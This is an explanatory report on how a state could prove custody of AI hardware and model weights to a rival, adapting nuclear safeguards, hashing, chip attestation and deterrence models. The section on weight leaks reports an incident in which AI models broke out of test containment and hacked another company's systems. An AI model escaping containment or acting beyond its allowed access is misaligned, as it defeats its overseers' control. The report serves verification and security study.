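# Seals, cameras and attestation for AI clusters and model weights: how custody could be shown to a rival

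## How nuclear inspectors keep track of material, and what differs for AI

Custody verification for AI is the attempt to show a rival where an advanced AI system is and whether anyone has moved, changed or copied it. The system's hardware is the cluster, the AI chips, servers, storage and network that work as one machine inside a data center. Its model weights are the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with that file, ordinary software and enough chips can run the model. The host, which papers on AI verification often call the "prover", is the state or company that owns the cluster and the weights. It has to convince the verifier, which may be a rival state or an inspectorate acting for one.

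Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will not stand by while a competitor builds AI strong enough to dominate them, and that they can sabotage the project through actions ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. A government that reasons this way may tolerate a rival's project if it has evidence that the project is confined, and threaten it otherwise. This gives the host a reason to let inspectors in.

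The closest working precedent is nuclear safeguards, the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept these checks on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. Accountancy establishes how much material there is. Containment and surveillance (seals, enclosures, cameras and other sensors) keep that count valid until the inspectors return.

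### Balancing the books

Accountancy resembles stocktaking. The operator of a plant declares what it holds, and inspectors count and measure enough of it to test the declaration. For a given area and period the balance is:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Suppose a store opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg. According to its records, it should then hold 90 kg. If inspectors measure 88 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for, and they have to decide whether measurement error could explain it.

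Inspectors can check fuel assemblies largely by counting them, because they are separate objects with serial numbers. Plants that process powders, gases and solutions are harder to check. The IAEA prepares a statistical evaluation for every such plant whose stock or throughput exceeds one "significant quantity", according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state could make a bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kg. The Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan has an annual capacity of 8 tonnes of plutonium, according to Fournier's *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (2016). As an illustration, a 1% error in measuring that flow would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. More generally, Richter notes in *Containment and Surveillance*, a chapter for the European safeguards association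 ESARDA, that the probability of detecting a diversion falls as stock and flow grow.

### Preserving the result between visits

Inspectors cannot measure everything every week, so they use containment and surveillance to ensure that a measurement from last year remains valid. *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), a training course from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, defines containment as the structural features of a facility, container or piece of equipment that prevent undetected access to the items inside, or undetected movement of them. It defines surveillance as the collection of information by inspectors or instruments to detect movement or tampering. Both serve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that what inspectors verified has not changed or moved since.

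The course teaches the idea with an exercise in which the class puts an object in a box and the instructor takes the box away overnight. The students have to propose ways to detect, the next morning, whether someone removed, replaced or altered the object. The difficulty is the same as in the real situation, because the party under suspicion has the box all night, with its own tools and no witnesses. A seal makes it hard for the instructor to hide having opened the box, but does not prevent the instructor from opening it.

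Richter reads the safeguards agreements as giving containment and surveillance a supporting role. A broken seal is an anomaly, but it may have an innocent cause, such as a careless forklift driver, so inspectors need to measure the material again to establish whether any is missing. If the seal is intact, they can rely on the earlier measurement instead of repeating it.

Richter adds, however, that the drafters of those agreements had accessible material in mind. Much of today's material sits behind heavy shielding or in thick-walled casks that nobody intends to reopen for stocktaking, so inspectors rely mainly on seals and cameras. Richter points out that inspectors cannot calculate a probability of detection where they take no quantitative measurements.

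### One container of spent fuel

Inspectors combine these methods to track fuel at CANDU reactors, a Canadian heavy-water design. Operators replace fuel bundles several times a day, and radiation detectors count each bundle as it leaves the core and enters the cooling pond, as Fournier describes. In the pond, inspectors can confirm that the bundles are irradiated fuel and not dummies by looking for Cherenkov radiation, the faint glow irradiated fuel produces in water. The IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* includes the viewing device for this check.

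After about five years the fuel is cool enough to move, usually to a store within a few kilometers. The operator loads it into a cask, and a neutron detector mounted on the outside records the radiation level throughout the journey, so a change in the contents would change the reading. The detector can run on its battery for up to eight weeks. At the store the fuel goes from the cask into a silo. Gamma detectors at the silo's entry monitor the loading, and cameras record the movements around it.

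Inspectors then seal the silo. The IAEA's standard metal seal has a number on the outside and unique markings on the inside, which the agency records before issuing the seal. Nobody will normally see the fuel again, so from then on inspectors rely on the closure, the seal and the images to know what is in the silo.

On the next visit, the inspectors examine the enclosure for signs of any way in that bypasses the seal. They also check that the seal is intact and is the one they left. If it is metal, they replace it and take the old one to Vienna, where colleagues compare the markings inside with the record. They can check newer types on site. Other staff compare the camera images with the operator's declared activities. If everything agrees, the count made at the pond remains valid and the inspectors do not need to open the silo.

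If inspectors find a discrepancy, they may have to verify the fuel again, which is expensive. The IAEA reduces that risk at some sites by using two systems, so that the record continues if one fails. In the year to June 2025 it approved such a dual system for a dry store in Brazil, and in 2024 its inspectors verified casks in Canada by mapping their closure welds with a laser scanner. However, equipment cannot guarantee that inspectors will be allowed into a site. The IAEA (2026) reported that, after almost a year without access, it had lost continuity of knowledge of the material declared at the Iranian sites attacked in June 2025.

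### How large the system is

The IAEA publishes yearly counts of its seals, cameras and remotely monitored facilities. The table compares the figures for 2023 with those for 2022.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Seals verified | 25,600 | 26,000 |
| Surveillance cameras maintained | 1,414 | 1,376 |
| Facilities monitored remotely | 159 | 165 |
| Verifications in the field | 2,975 | 3,136 |
| Days in the field | 14,066 | 14,302 |

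In 2023 these measures covered 235,939 significant quantities of nuclear material at 1,367 facilities and other locations. Roughly one location in eight sent data to the agency remotely. The department had 848 staff, a regular budget of €162 million and €28 million in extra contributions, together about €800 a year for each significant quantity. The agency reports that its digital cameras, electronic seals and unattended sensors worked in more than 99.9% of uses between July 2024 and June 2025.

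A seal is evidence only about the material behind it, which limits how encouraging the nuclear record is for AI. A state could keep every seal intact and still hold a secret stock elsewhere. The IAEA therefore distinguishes findings about declared material from findings about all material. For 2024 it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. For 61 others it could draw that conclusion only about declared material, because it had not finished evaluating whether there was any undeclared material.

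The other limitation is political. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, accept safeguards only at selected facilities under voluntary agreements. Those two countries are also the most likely to host the clusters that a rival would worry about. Most of the IAEA's experience comes from states that had already agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, so it is a weaker guide to what one great power would let another's inspectors see.

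### What there is to guard in an AI cluster

A model's parameters are the individual numbers in its weights. One trillion parameters take up about 1 terabyte (TB) at one byte each, or 2 TB at two bytes each. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 1 TB.

Running the model takes more equipment than storing it. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 1 TB model needs at least thirteen of them to load, plus extra memory to run. A company with many users loads the same weights onto many such groups of chips at once, and it also keeps backups. Even an honest host therefore has many copies inside its own cluster and could almost never truthfully claim to have only one copy of a working model. The claim that matters is that no copy exists outside the cluster.

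Every proposal for guarding such a file uses two tools from cryptography. The first is the hash, a short fingerprint of data. A standard function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same 32 bytes, changing a single bit gives a very different result, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A host can hand over the hash of its weights on the first day without disclosing the weights. If the verifier later watches the stored file being hashed in a trustworthy way and the result matches, the file has not changed.

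A hash, however, identifies a file's exact bytes, not what the model can do. Another hour of training changes the hash. Storing the same weights in a different order also changes it, even though the model's abilities stay the same, so a verifier who searches for stray copies by hash would miss a reordered copy.

The second tool is the encryption key, a short secret number, typically 16 or 32 bytes long, that a computer uses to scramble a file and later restore it. A thief can't use encrypted weights without the key, so a custodian can control a terabyte of weights by guarding a 32-byte key. The basic problem remains, because the key is also information and can be copied as easily as the weights.

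Nuclear inspectors depend on cryptography for their equipment. Sandia National Laboratories' course distinguishes encryption, which keeps outsiders from reading data, from authentication, which shows the recipient that a message came from the right device and wasn't altered in transit. The course describes digital signatures as the preferred method of authentication. The device signs with a private key that never leaves it, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A verifier of AI clusters would use the same techniques on its cameras and seals, however it handled the weights.

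### A copied file leaves no gap

Removing plutonium from a store reduces the stock there, but copying model weights leaves the originals in place, with the same length and the same hash. The closing stock in the balance equation is therefore unchanged, and the books still balance after the theft.

Accountancy, the fundamental measure for plutonium, can confirm that the weights are present and unaltered, but it cannot detect whether someone has copied them. Evidence that no copy has left must come entirely from containment and surveillance, which Richter calls auxiliary measures. If a seal on a silo breaks, inspectors can verify the fuel again, at some cost. They have no such fallback if a server goes a night without cameras, because a second hash would be the same whether or not someone had copied the weights. The nearest nuclear parallel is Richter's cask that nobody plans to reopen, but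 a determined inspectorate could still insist on opening it.

AI also leaves less time to react. The IAEA classifies a state's possible routes to weapons material by how long each would take, and its shortest category is two years or less. A copy of model weights needs no chemical processing or metalwork and is ready to run as soon as it reaches suitable chips.

The hardware, by contrast, is like plutonium in that removing a server from a hall leaves one fewer there. Chips and servers have serial numbers, so inspectors can count them as they count fuel assemblies, without the measurement errors that occur at a reprocessing plant. If a rack should hold 72 chips and holds 71, one is missing. Someone could still swap a chip for a look-alike. Chips also fail often enough that technicians at a large site routinely carry replacements in and broken parts out, so the records need to include every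 such movement.

Owners can also misuse hardware without moving it. Inspectors face this problem with research reactors, which can produce undeclared plutonium if they run at higher power than the operator states. Fournier describes a monitor that calculates a reactor's power from the temperature and flow of its cooling water, so that inspectors can follow up readings above a set threshold. A cluster that has not moved may also be running computations that its host never declared, and an intact seal on the door would be no evidence against this.

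Controlling hardware puts some limit on how useful a hidden copy can be. Two servers with eight H100 chips each have 1.28 TB of memory in total, enough to load the 1 TB model and serve a small group of users. Serving millions of people, or running thousands of copies in parallel on research, takes a large cluster and a lot of power. A verifier who could account for most of the world's advanced chips would therefore have a fair chance of noticing a stolen model in use on that scale, but very little chance of noticing one running on two servers.

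## Stating what is to be proved, and the problem of silent copies

The host and the verifier have to agree on the custody claims before the verifier can choose seals or cameras. These claims are what the host wants the verifier to believe about the host's hardware and weights. Most of them refer to a monitored boundary, and the verifier tries to account for everything that crosses it, including data. The boundary can enclose a chip, a server, a group of racks, a hall or a whole site.

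A rival would want to hear five claims:

1. All the hardware the host declared is here.
2. Nobody has modified it.
3. These are the same weights as before.
4. No copy of the weights has left since monitoring began.
5. No copy of the weights exists anywhere else.

### The evidence for each claim

Inspectors can establish that hardware is present by counting it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to ensure that none leave. They think this could begin immediately if governments granted access.

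They also discuss chips that report their location by answering signals from servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the device that sent it is at most 1,500 km from the server. But each chip signs its replies with a private key, and someone who extracted the key could have a different device answer in the chip's name. Both methods also cover only the chips that the verifier knows about, so Scher and Thiergart would track chips through the supply chain from the factory onwards.

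Modification is harder to rule out, because an altered chip can look and perform like the original. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of that work has inspectors examine chips for tampering as well as count them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, treats any information-processing chip that the relying side did not make itself as untrusted, even after inspection. It says that full assurance against a highly capable tamperer may never be possible. Inspectors could still compare the hardware with a reference sample on the first day and seal it. They could then claim that nobody has changed it since that day, but not that it was clean to begin with.

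For the weights, the evidence is a matching hash from a device the verifier trusts. The verifier also has to know that the machines load the hashed file, because the host could keep the approved file on a disk and run a different one. Attestation, a chip's signed report of what hardware it is and what software it has loaded, is meant to provide that assurance.

A model in training keeps changing, so its host can only claim that each version developed from the previous one. One of the working draft's example treaty rules would require giving at least one independent body a hash of every saved version.

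To show that no copy has left, the verifier needs a record of everything that crossed the boundary, including network traffic, storage devices, people and radio signals. Even a short gap in the record could hide a copy, because at 100 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a data center link, 1 TB takes 80 seconds to send. But the claim has a starting date and a defined boundary, so the verifier can at least list the ways out and cover them one by one.

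The claim that no copy exists anywhere is not tied to a particular time or to a physical object that can be inspected. Harack, Trager and colleagues describe the general difficulty in *Verification for International AI Governance*. A state can show that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but showing that it lacks one may take a great deal of evidence of many kinds, and the other side may still doubt it.

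### Two hosts that give the same answers

For weights, the difficulty is worse than a shortage of evidence. Suppose two hosts, A and B, have identical clusters running identical weights. The night before the inspectors arrive, A copies its weights to a drive and locks it in a vault in another city, while B makes no copy. Monitoring starts at both sites the next morning.

Copying a file only reads it, so A's cluster is in the same state as B's. Call that state S. In any test of the cluster or the weights, the verifier issues some challenge c and receives an answer that depends on S and c:

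answer = T(S, c)

S is the same for both hosts, so the answer is the same for every challenge, including challenges that nobody has invented yet. If the test involves chance, each possible answer is equally likely at both sites. The rule for updating beliefs on evidence gives:

odds of a copy after the test = odds before the test × P(answer if there is a copy) ÷ P(answer if there is no copy)

The two probabilities are equal, so the odds don't change. A verifier who starts out thinking there is a 30% chance of a hidden copy will still think so after a year of testing.

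One of the argument's two premises is that the copying left no trace inside the boundary. Computers keep access logs, and drives count how much data they have read, so a careless host might leave evidence. But the host had full control of the machines before monitoring began, so it could have edited the logs, replaced the drives, or taken an old backup and deleted its entry from the inventory.

The verifier can do more about the other premise, which is that it looks only inside the boundary. The people who made a hidden copy or guard it could reveal it, and Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective for a wide range of claims. Intelligence services might also find the drive or notice somebody using the model. If they would find a hidden copy half the time, and they find nothing, the verifier's probability that one exists falls from 30% to about 18%. Better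 intelligence that still found nothing would lower it further, but the host can't do much to speed this up, because it can't show the verifier every drive in the country.

According to Harack and colleagues, inspectorates usually deal with negative claims by concentrating on what the other side has declared, searching separately for omissions, and relying on some key input being finite. If a state has a known quantity of computing power and can account for nearly all of it, only a little remains for anything secret. This works for chips but fails for storage, because a 1 TB memory card is a consumer product and nobody could account for all of them.

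### Ways round the problem

The host could create the weights inside the boundary. Training starts from random numbers, which are worthless to a thief, and adjusts them over very many steps. If the verifier closes the boundary before the first step, no copy can predate the monitoring. To show that no copy exists elsewhere, the host then only has to show that none has left, which the verifier can hope to check. Both sides could contribute to the random starting values, so that the host couldn't slip in a model it had already trained elsewhere. The hashes of the saved versions would form a chain from the first step to the finished model.

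This is the most convincing answer available, but the boundary has to hold for the months that a large training run takes, while technicians keep replacing failed parts. The approach does not help with models that already exist. Developers also often build a new model on an older one, and a host that has the older one outside the boundary may not need to smuggle out the new one.

The host could also train a twin of the model elsewhere with the same data and code, but that would cost far more than copying it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study by Nevo and colleagues, gives estimates of thousands of chip-years and $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Training a twin in secret would therefore require a secret cluster, which a verifier would have some chance of finding.

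Another approach is to make copies useless without a key. If the weights leave the protected part of a chip only in encrypted form, and the host doesn't have sole control of the key, the host can't run its copies elsewhere, however many it holds. This doesn't work for weights that the host has already held in readable form, because it could encrypt the file in front of the inspectors and keep a readable copy. Encryption therefore works best for weights that the host also trained inside the boundary.

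Cryptographers have designed a quantum method for proving that data was deleted, called "certified deletion", but it offers little help with model weights. It relies on the fact that nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. The sender encodes an encrypted message in quantum particles, and the recipient can later measure them in a way that destroys the information needed to read the message. The measurement results serve as a certificate of deletion. The scheme only works if the message was in quantum form from the start, and model weights are ordinary bits, which anyone with access can read repeatedly without disturbing them. Storing the weights in quantum particles wouldn't help for long, because today's AI chips would need them as ordinary bits to run the model.

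### The owner as the suspect

Much of the published work on protecting weights concerns theft. The RAND study lists 38 ways to steal them and defines five security levels, each based on the attackers a system at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Monitoring of weight copies across the company's network |
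| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central weight storage, software interfaces that make copying harder |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on the rate at which data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND judged in 2024 that no organization could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since set out a first version of the requirements. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, but stressed that no company states this publicly.

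The levels from SL3 upwards cover disgruntled employees as well as outside hackers, but they assume that the owner of the weights wants to prevent copying. In custody verification, the owner is the one suspected of making the copy. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its domestic companies collude. The colluders would then run the access logs, hire the guards, hold the keys and investigate the alarms. A host could meet every requirement of SL5 and still, with its management's approval, keep a copy in a vault that is well protected against theft.

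Many of the measures are still useful if the verifier helps operate them. For example, RAND's rule that several people must authorize sensitive actions would constrain the host if one of those people worked for the verifier. A limit on how fast data can leave would also constrain the host if the verifier could inspect the device that enforces it. RAND also recommends keeping the weights in a small number of controlled systems. Scher and Thiergart, writing about verification, similarly suggest using strong security to keep weights from leaving a data center and then monitoring that data center closely.

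Even an honest host needs good security to keep its custody claims true. If a third country steals the weights, the host's statement that no copy has left is false. The monitoring equipment can add to the risk of theft, because the verifier may want the weights for itself. The working draft makes the same assumption and requires that the verification system not lower the site's security.

### What the host could do with a hidden copy

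If a verifier can't rule out a hidden copy, it needs to know how much one would matter. Governments have accepted imperfect verification before. Harack and colleagues quote George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, who told senators considering a missile treaty in 1988 that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". They also compare two weapons treaties. States agreed to ban chemical weapons only after spending decades solving the problem of verification. They banned biological weapons without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them.

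A host already has the model in its own cluster, so a second copy is valuable mainly for what the monitored one can't do. The host could run the hidden copy for purposes the agreement forbids, and it would still have the model if a rival destroyed the cluster. Such a backup would weaken the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, because a strike on a data center sets a project back much less if the finished weights are also stored elsewhere.

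According to RAND, a thief needs two things to run stolen weights, computing power and the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into). A host that copies its own model already has the architecture, along with the software and the engineers. Computing power is cheap at small scale. RAND estimates that it costs less than $0.005 per thousand tokens (fragments of words), which works out at under $7 for a million words of output.

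A single server is enough if its chips have more memory than the H100. Eight chips with 141 GB each, such as Nvidia's H200, have 1,128 GB in total, so a 1 TB model fits with 128 GB left over, which the server needs to keep track of the conversations it is handling. If each long conversation took 4 GB, for example, the server could handle about thirty at once. It draws around 10 kilowatts, about as much as four electric kettles, and could be housed in an ordinary office building.

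On the same assumptions, larger uses would need the following.

| Simultaneous conversations | Servers | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 8 | 10 kW |
| 3,000 | 100 | 800 | 1 MW |
| 30,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 10 MW |
| 1 million | 33,000 | 264,000 | 330 MW |

A large operator would use its memory more efficiently, so the real figures for the bottom rows would be lower. The host could also round the weights to fewer digits, which shrinks the file but somewhat reduces quality. Neither changes the conclusion that thirty analysts or hackers could use a hidden copy without anyone noticing the electricity use, while a site that draws hundreds of megawatts would be very hard to hide.

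Training a successor to the hidden model also takes a lot of hardware. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* (July 2026), Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model. Huawei could supply only 16,000.

Chip accounting would limit the use of a hidden copy but not prevent it. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and the verifier can account for 99% of them. The remaining 10,000 could run at most 1,250 copies of the 1 TB model on eight-chip servers. Those chips are enough for a serious secret research program or hacking campaign, but far fewer than a developer like DeepSeek says it needs for training.

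The limit depends on knowing the total, which nobody knows at present. Transformer reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained its model Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips that were either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. Harack and colleagues add that chips might also be made in secret.

The limit may also loosen over time. Harack and colleagues plan for a future in which developers can train a model across many scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency, and better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given ability. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run. Even a large secret operation might show no outward sign if it had no public users. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025)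 gives disinformation farms, cyberattacks and unsafe research as examples of large deployments that some checks would miss.

### Leaks of weights and imitation of models

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers access to its language model LLaMA, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum, where anyone could download them. In January 2024 a model close to GPT-4 in performance appeared online. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an early Mistral model and said that an employee of a customer with advance access had leaked it.

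The Meta and Mistral leaks both apparently began with someone who had legitimate access to the file. The companies learned of the copying because the copier published the file. A state that copied its own model would have strong reason to keep the copy secret.

Public reports are a poor guide to how often this happens. National security experts told RAND that victims and governments never reveal the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they know of, and RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced hackers go undiscovered for years. AI systems are also a source of risk. Transformer reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's models had broken out of containment during an internal test and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was not a theft of OpenAI's weights, but a host would have to consider whether a model in its cluster could send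 data out without anyone ordering it to.

Competitors can also copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to someone else's model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model has different weights and may have a different architecture, but it acquires some of the original's abilities. A million answers of a thousand words each come to only about 6 GB of text, less than 1% of the size of a 1 TB model.

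Distillation became a diplomatic issue in 2026. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Kratsios and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called training Chinese models on the outputs of Claude and ChatGPT "stealing". Transformer points out that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation rather than from its developers' own work. The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 were also very uncertain how effective distillation and related attacks were.

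No seal or camera at the original cluster could detect distillation, because the answers leave the cluster as ordinary service to customers. Every custody claim about the weights would remain true. A treaty that aims to confine a model's abilities would therefore have to limit who can use the model and how much, in addition to guarding the file. RAND's levels include a few such measures, such as a cap on queries from one account. But a host that wanted to distill its own model could pose as an ordinary customer, and could get around the cap by using thousands of accounts.

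### Deterring a host that wants to avoid being caught

A verifier that can't make cheating impossible can still try to deter it. Aumann and Lindell formalized this idea for cryptography in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. They consider parties who distrust each other but compute something together from private data. Earlier work mostly assumed either that everyone follows the rules, which requires too much trust, or that someone will break them regardless of the consequences, which takes a lot of computation to protect against. Aumann and Lindell describe an adversary between these two, who will cheat if it can do so without being caught. They think this fits many commercial, political and diplomatic situations.

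Aumann and Lindell measure a protocol's protection by its deterrence factor ε, the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. In one of their constructions, one party prepares ten scrambled versions of the agreed computation, and the other opens nine at random to inspect them and uses the tenth. Someone who has corrupted one version escapes detection only if it is the unopened one, so ε is 9/10. Aumann and Lindell stress that cheating can still succeed, in which case the cheater may learn the other side's secrets.

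The working draft on compute verification applies this to treaties. Let p be the probability of detecting a violation, L the cost to the cheater of being caught, and G the gain from cheating. Cheating does not pay if:

p × L > G

If the gain is worth 10 units and the penalty is 40, a detection probability above 25% is enough to deter cheating. According to the draft, this favors the verifier, because a host that wants to stay hidden has to avoid detection every time. If each day of forbidden computing carries a 5% chance of discovery, the chance that the verifier catches at least one day's violation within sixty days is about 95%.

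Copying the weights is a single act, however, so the host faces the 5% only once. Inspectors who detect forbidden computing can stop it, and the host loses whatever the computation would have produced. But the verifier can't undo copying, so a host caught after copying its weights may be punished and still have the copy.

This changes the condition for deterrence. If detection cancels the gain, the host receives G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so p must exceed G ÷ (G + L). If the host keeps the gain either way, p must exceed G ÷ L. The table shows the difference for a fixed penalty of 40.

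| Gain from cheating | Detection needed if the host loses the gain | Detection needed if the host keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | above 20% | above 25% |
| 30 | above 43% | above 75% |
| 100 | above 71% | no probability is high enough |

When the gain is small, it matters little whether the host keeps it after being caught. But even certain detection would not deter a host that could keep a gain larger than the penalty. A government that expected a hidden copy to decide a conflict might conclude that the gain outweighed the penalty.

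A verifier can partly make up for being unable to detect a secret copy by watching for its use. A copy on a drive in a vault gives the host insurance against an attack but produces no output. To get more from it, the host has to run it day after day on chips that it must also hide, and each day gives the verifier another chance to detect it. If the verifier can then have the chips shut down, the host loses at least its future gains from running the copy. Watching for use works better against a secret cluster than against a single server in an office.

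The host also partly controls the probability of detection. The working draft points out that a state can build replicas of the verification equipment and rehearse attacks on them in secret. It would then use only an attack that had worked reliably. A seal that catches 90% of attacks in open trials might catch far fewer of those selected this way.

Detection leads to a penalty only if the verifier can show that someone cheated. A hash can fail to match because of deliberate tampering, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flips a bit. If the verifier detects half of all violations but can prove intent in only 40% of those, the host's chance of being punished for a violation is 20%, not 50%. Treating every fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. The working draft therefore recommends that both sides test the system for typical false alarms before relying on it, and agree in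 advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends with a finding of either a malfunction or a deliberate violation.

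## Taking the first inventory before anything is sealed

A seal can only show that nothing has changed since an inspector applied it. If the rack held a dummy server or an unlisted cable that day, the seal won't reveal it. Inspectors therefore need a baseline record of the hardware, connections and data inside the monitored boundary, and they need to check it themselves before sealing anything.

Once the baseline inventory is complete, any unlisted item found inside the boundary must have arrived later, and the host can't leave a spare drive in the hall and carry it out a year later. If the host plans to train a new model inside the boundary, the baseline also helps to show that no older model is hidden there when training starts. It can't reveal copies that left before the inventory was taken.

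### Counting the chips

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an on-site inspection for US export controls that would need few changes to work for a first inventory. The host first sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping and receiving records, and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. On site, the inspectors check the identity of those staff, compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the inventory, and take photographs stamped with time and location. They would also open some servers and photograph the circuit boards as a baseline for later inspections.

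Serial numbers alone are weak evidence. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling Nvidia-powered servers to China. The men allegedly kept thousands of empty server shells in Southeast Asia to fool inspectors, according to *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Camera images show workers using hair dryers to move serial-number stickers from real servers to the shells. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

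Scher and Thiergart recommend testing that the equipment works and examining the labels for tampering. A stronger check is to power up each chip and have it sign a random number with its private key, which an empty shell can't do. A host that had extracted the key could still fake the signature, and they think it is unclear how well the H100 protects its key.

Inspectors who check only a sample need to know what they might miss. If a share p of the chips is fake and they check n at random:

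chance of finding at least one fake = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 300 checks, inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a host that has faked 1% of its chips. But in a cluster of 4,000 chips, a host needs to remove only eight to run one hidden copy of a 1 TB model. It would then have to fake just 0.2% of the chips, and inspectors making 300 checks would catch it less than half the time. For the baseline, it makes sense to collect a signature from every chip, which software can do automatically, and to physically examine only a sample.

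*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes collecting several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server builders to find chips missing from the host's list. These records could expose a host that bought 5,000 chips and declared 4,000. But Avellar and Grunewald point out that export filings show total shipments, not current stock. The host would therefore also have to document the chips it had resold or scrapped.

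### Comparing expected and measured power

Because undeclared chips use electricity when they run, inspectors can look for them by comparing the declared equipment's expected draw with a meter on the supply. Scher and Thiergart put the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so 4,000 of them should draw 5.2 megawatts. If the estimate and the meter together are uncertain by 2%, that leaves a margin of 104 kilowatts, enough to run 80 undeclared chips. Power accounting could therefore expose a hidden row of racks but would probably miss a single hidden server.

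The comparison is harder in a hall that mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with ordinary computers. Scher and Thiergart also cite an estimate that computing per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. If the hidden chips were two years newer than the declared ones, the same 104 kilowatts would provide about two and a half times as much computing.

A chip's power draw also depends on how hard it is working. Inspectors could ask the host to run every declared chip at full load during the measurement, but the host could switch off any undeclared chips until the inspectors left, so the check is more useful if the meters stay in place afterwards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists suitable sensors and reliable predictions of a workload's power use as open research problems.

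### Cables, radios and management ports

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting network taps on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. A single missed cable would defeat the arrangement, so inspectors have to follow every cable from end to end and photograph both connections. They should also record the empty ports, where somebody could plug in a cable later.

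Most servers contain a small separate computer that lets technicians restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely, even when the main processors are off. This computer often connects through a management port to its own network, which inspectors would miss if they traced only the cables that carry the AI work.

The host should list and remove any wireless parts. Inspectors can then measure radio signals in the hall while the cluster is running, as a baseline for later readings. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* ranks power lines and radio as the hidden channels that could carry the most data, so the cable plan has to include the electricity supply. Tracing cables can't rule out hidden features inside the chips.

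### Registering the weights

Next, the inspectors record a hash for every model file inside the boundary, including backups, versions in other number formats, and checkpoints (versions saved during training). A device the verifier trusts, reading directly from the drives at 2 GB per second, would take a little over eight minutes to hash a 1 TB file.

The device could also hash the file in pieces. A 1 TB file contains a million 1 MB pieces, and their hashes take up only 32 MB. On later visits the inspectors could check a few hundred randomly chosen pieces without reading the whole file.

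A match at a later visit shows that the file is unchanged, but not that it is the only copy or that it is the model the host declared. The host could register an outdated model, or a terabyte of random numbers, under the name of its best system, and the file would pass every later check.

To connect the hash with a working model, inspectors can load the registered file on separate machines and check whether it reproduces answers the cluster has given. According to the working draft, exact reproduction is possible if the host records the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the work among the chips, and how many requests it processed together. A match is good evidence that the registered file produced those answers, but the host could still have a better model on a drive it described as empty.

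### Proving that the remaining storage is empty

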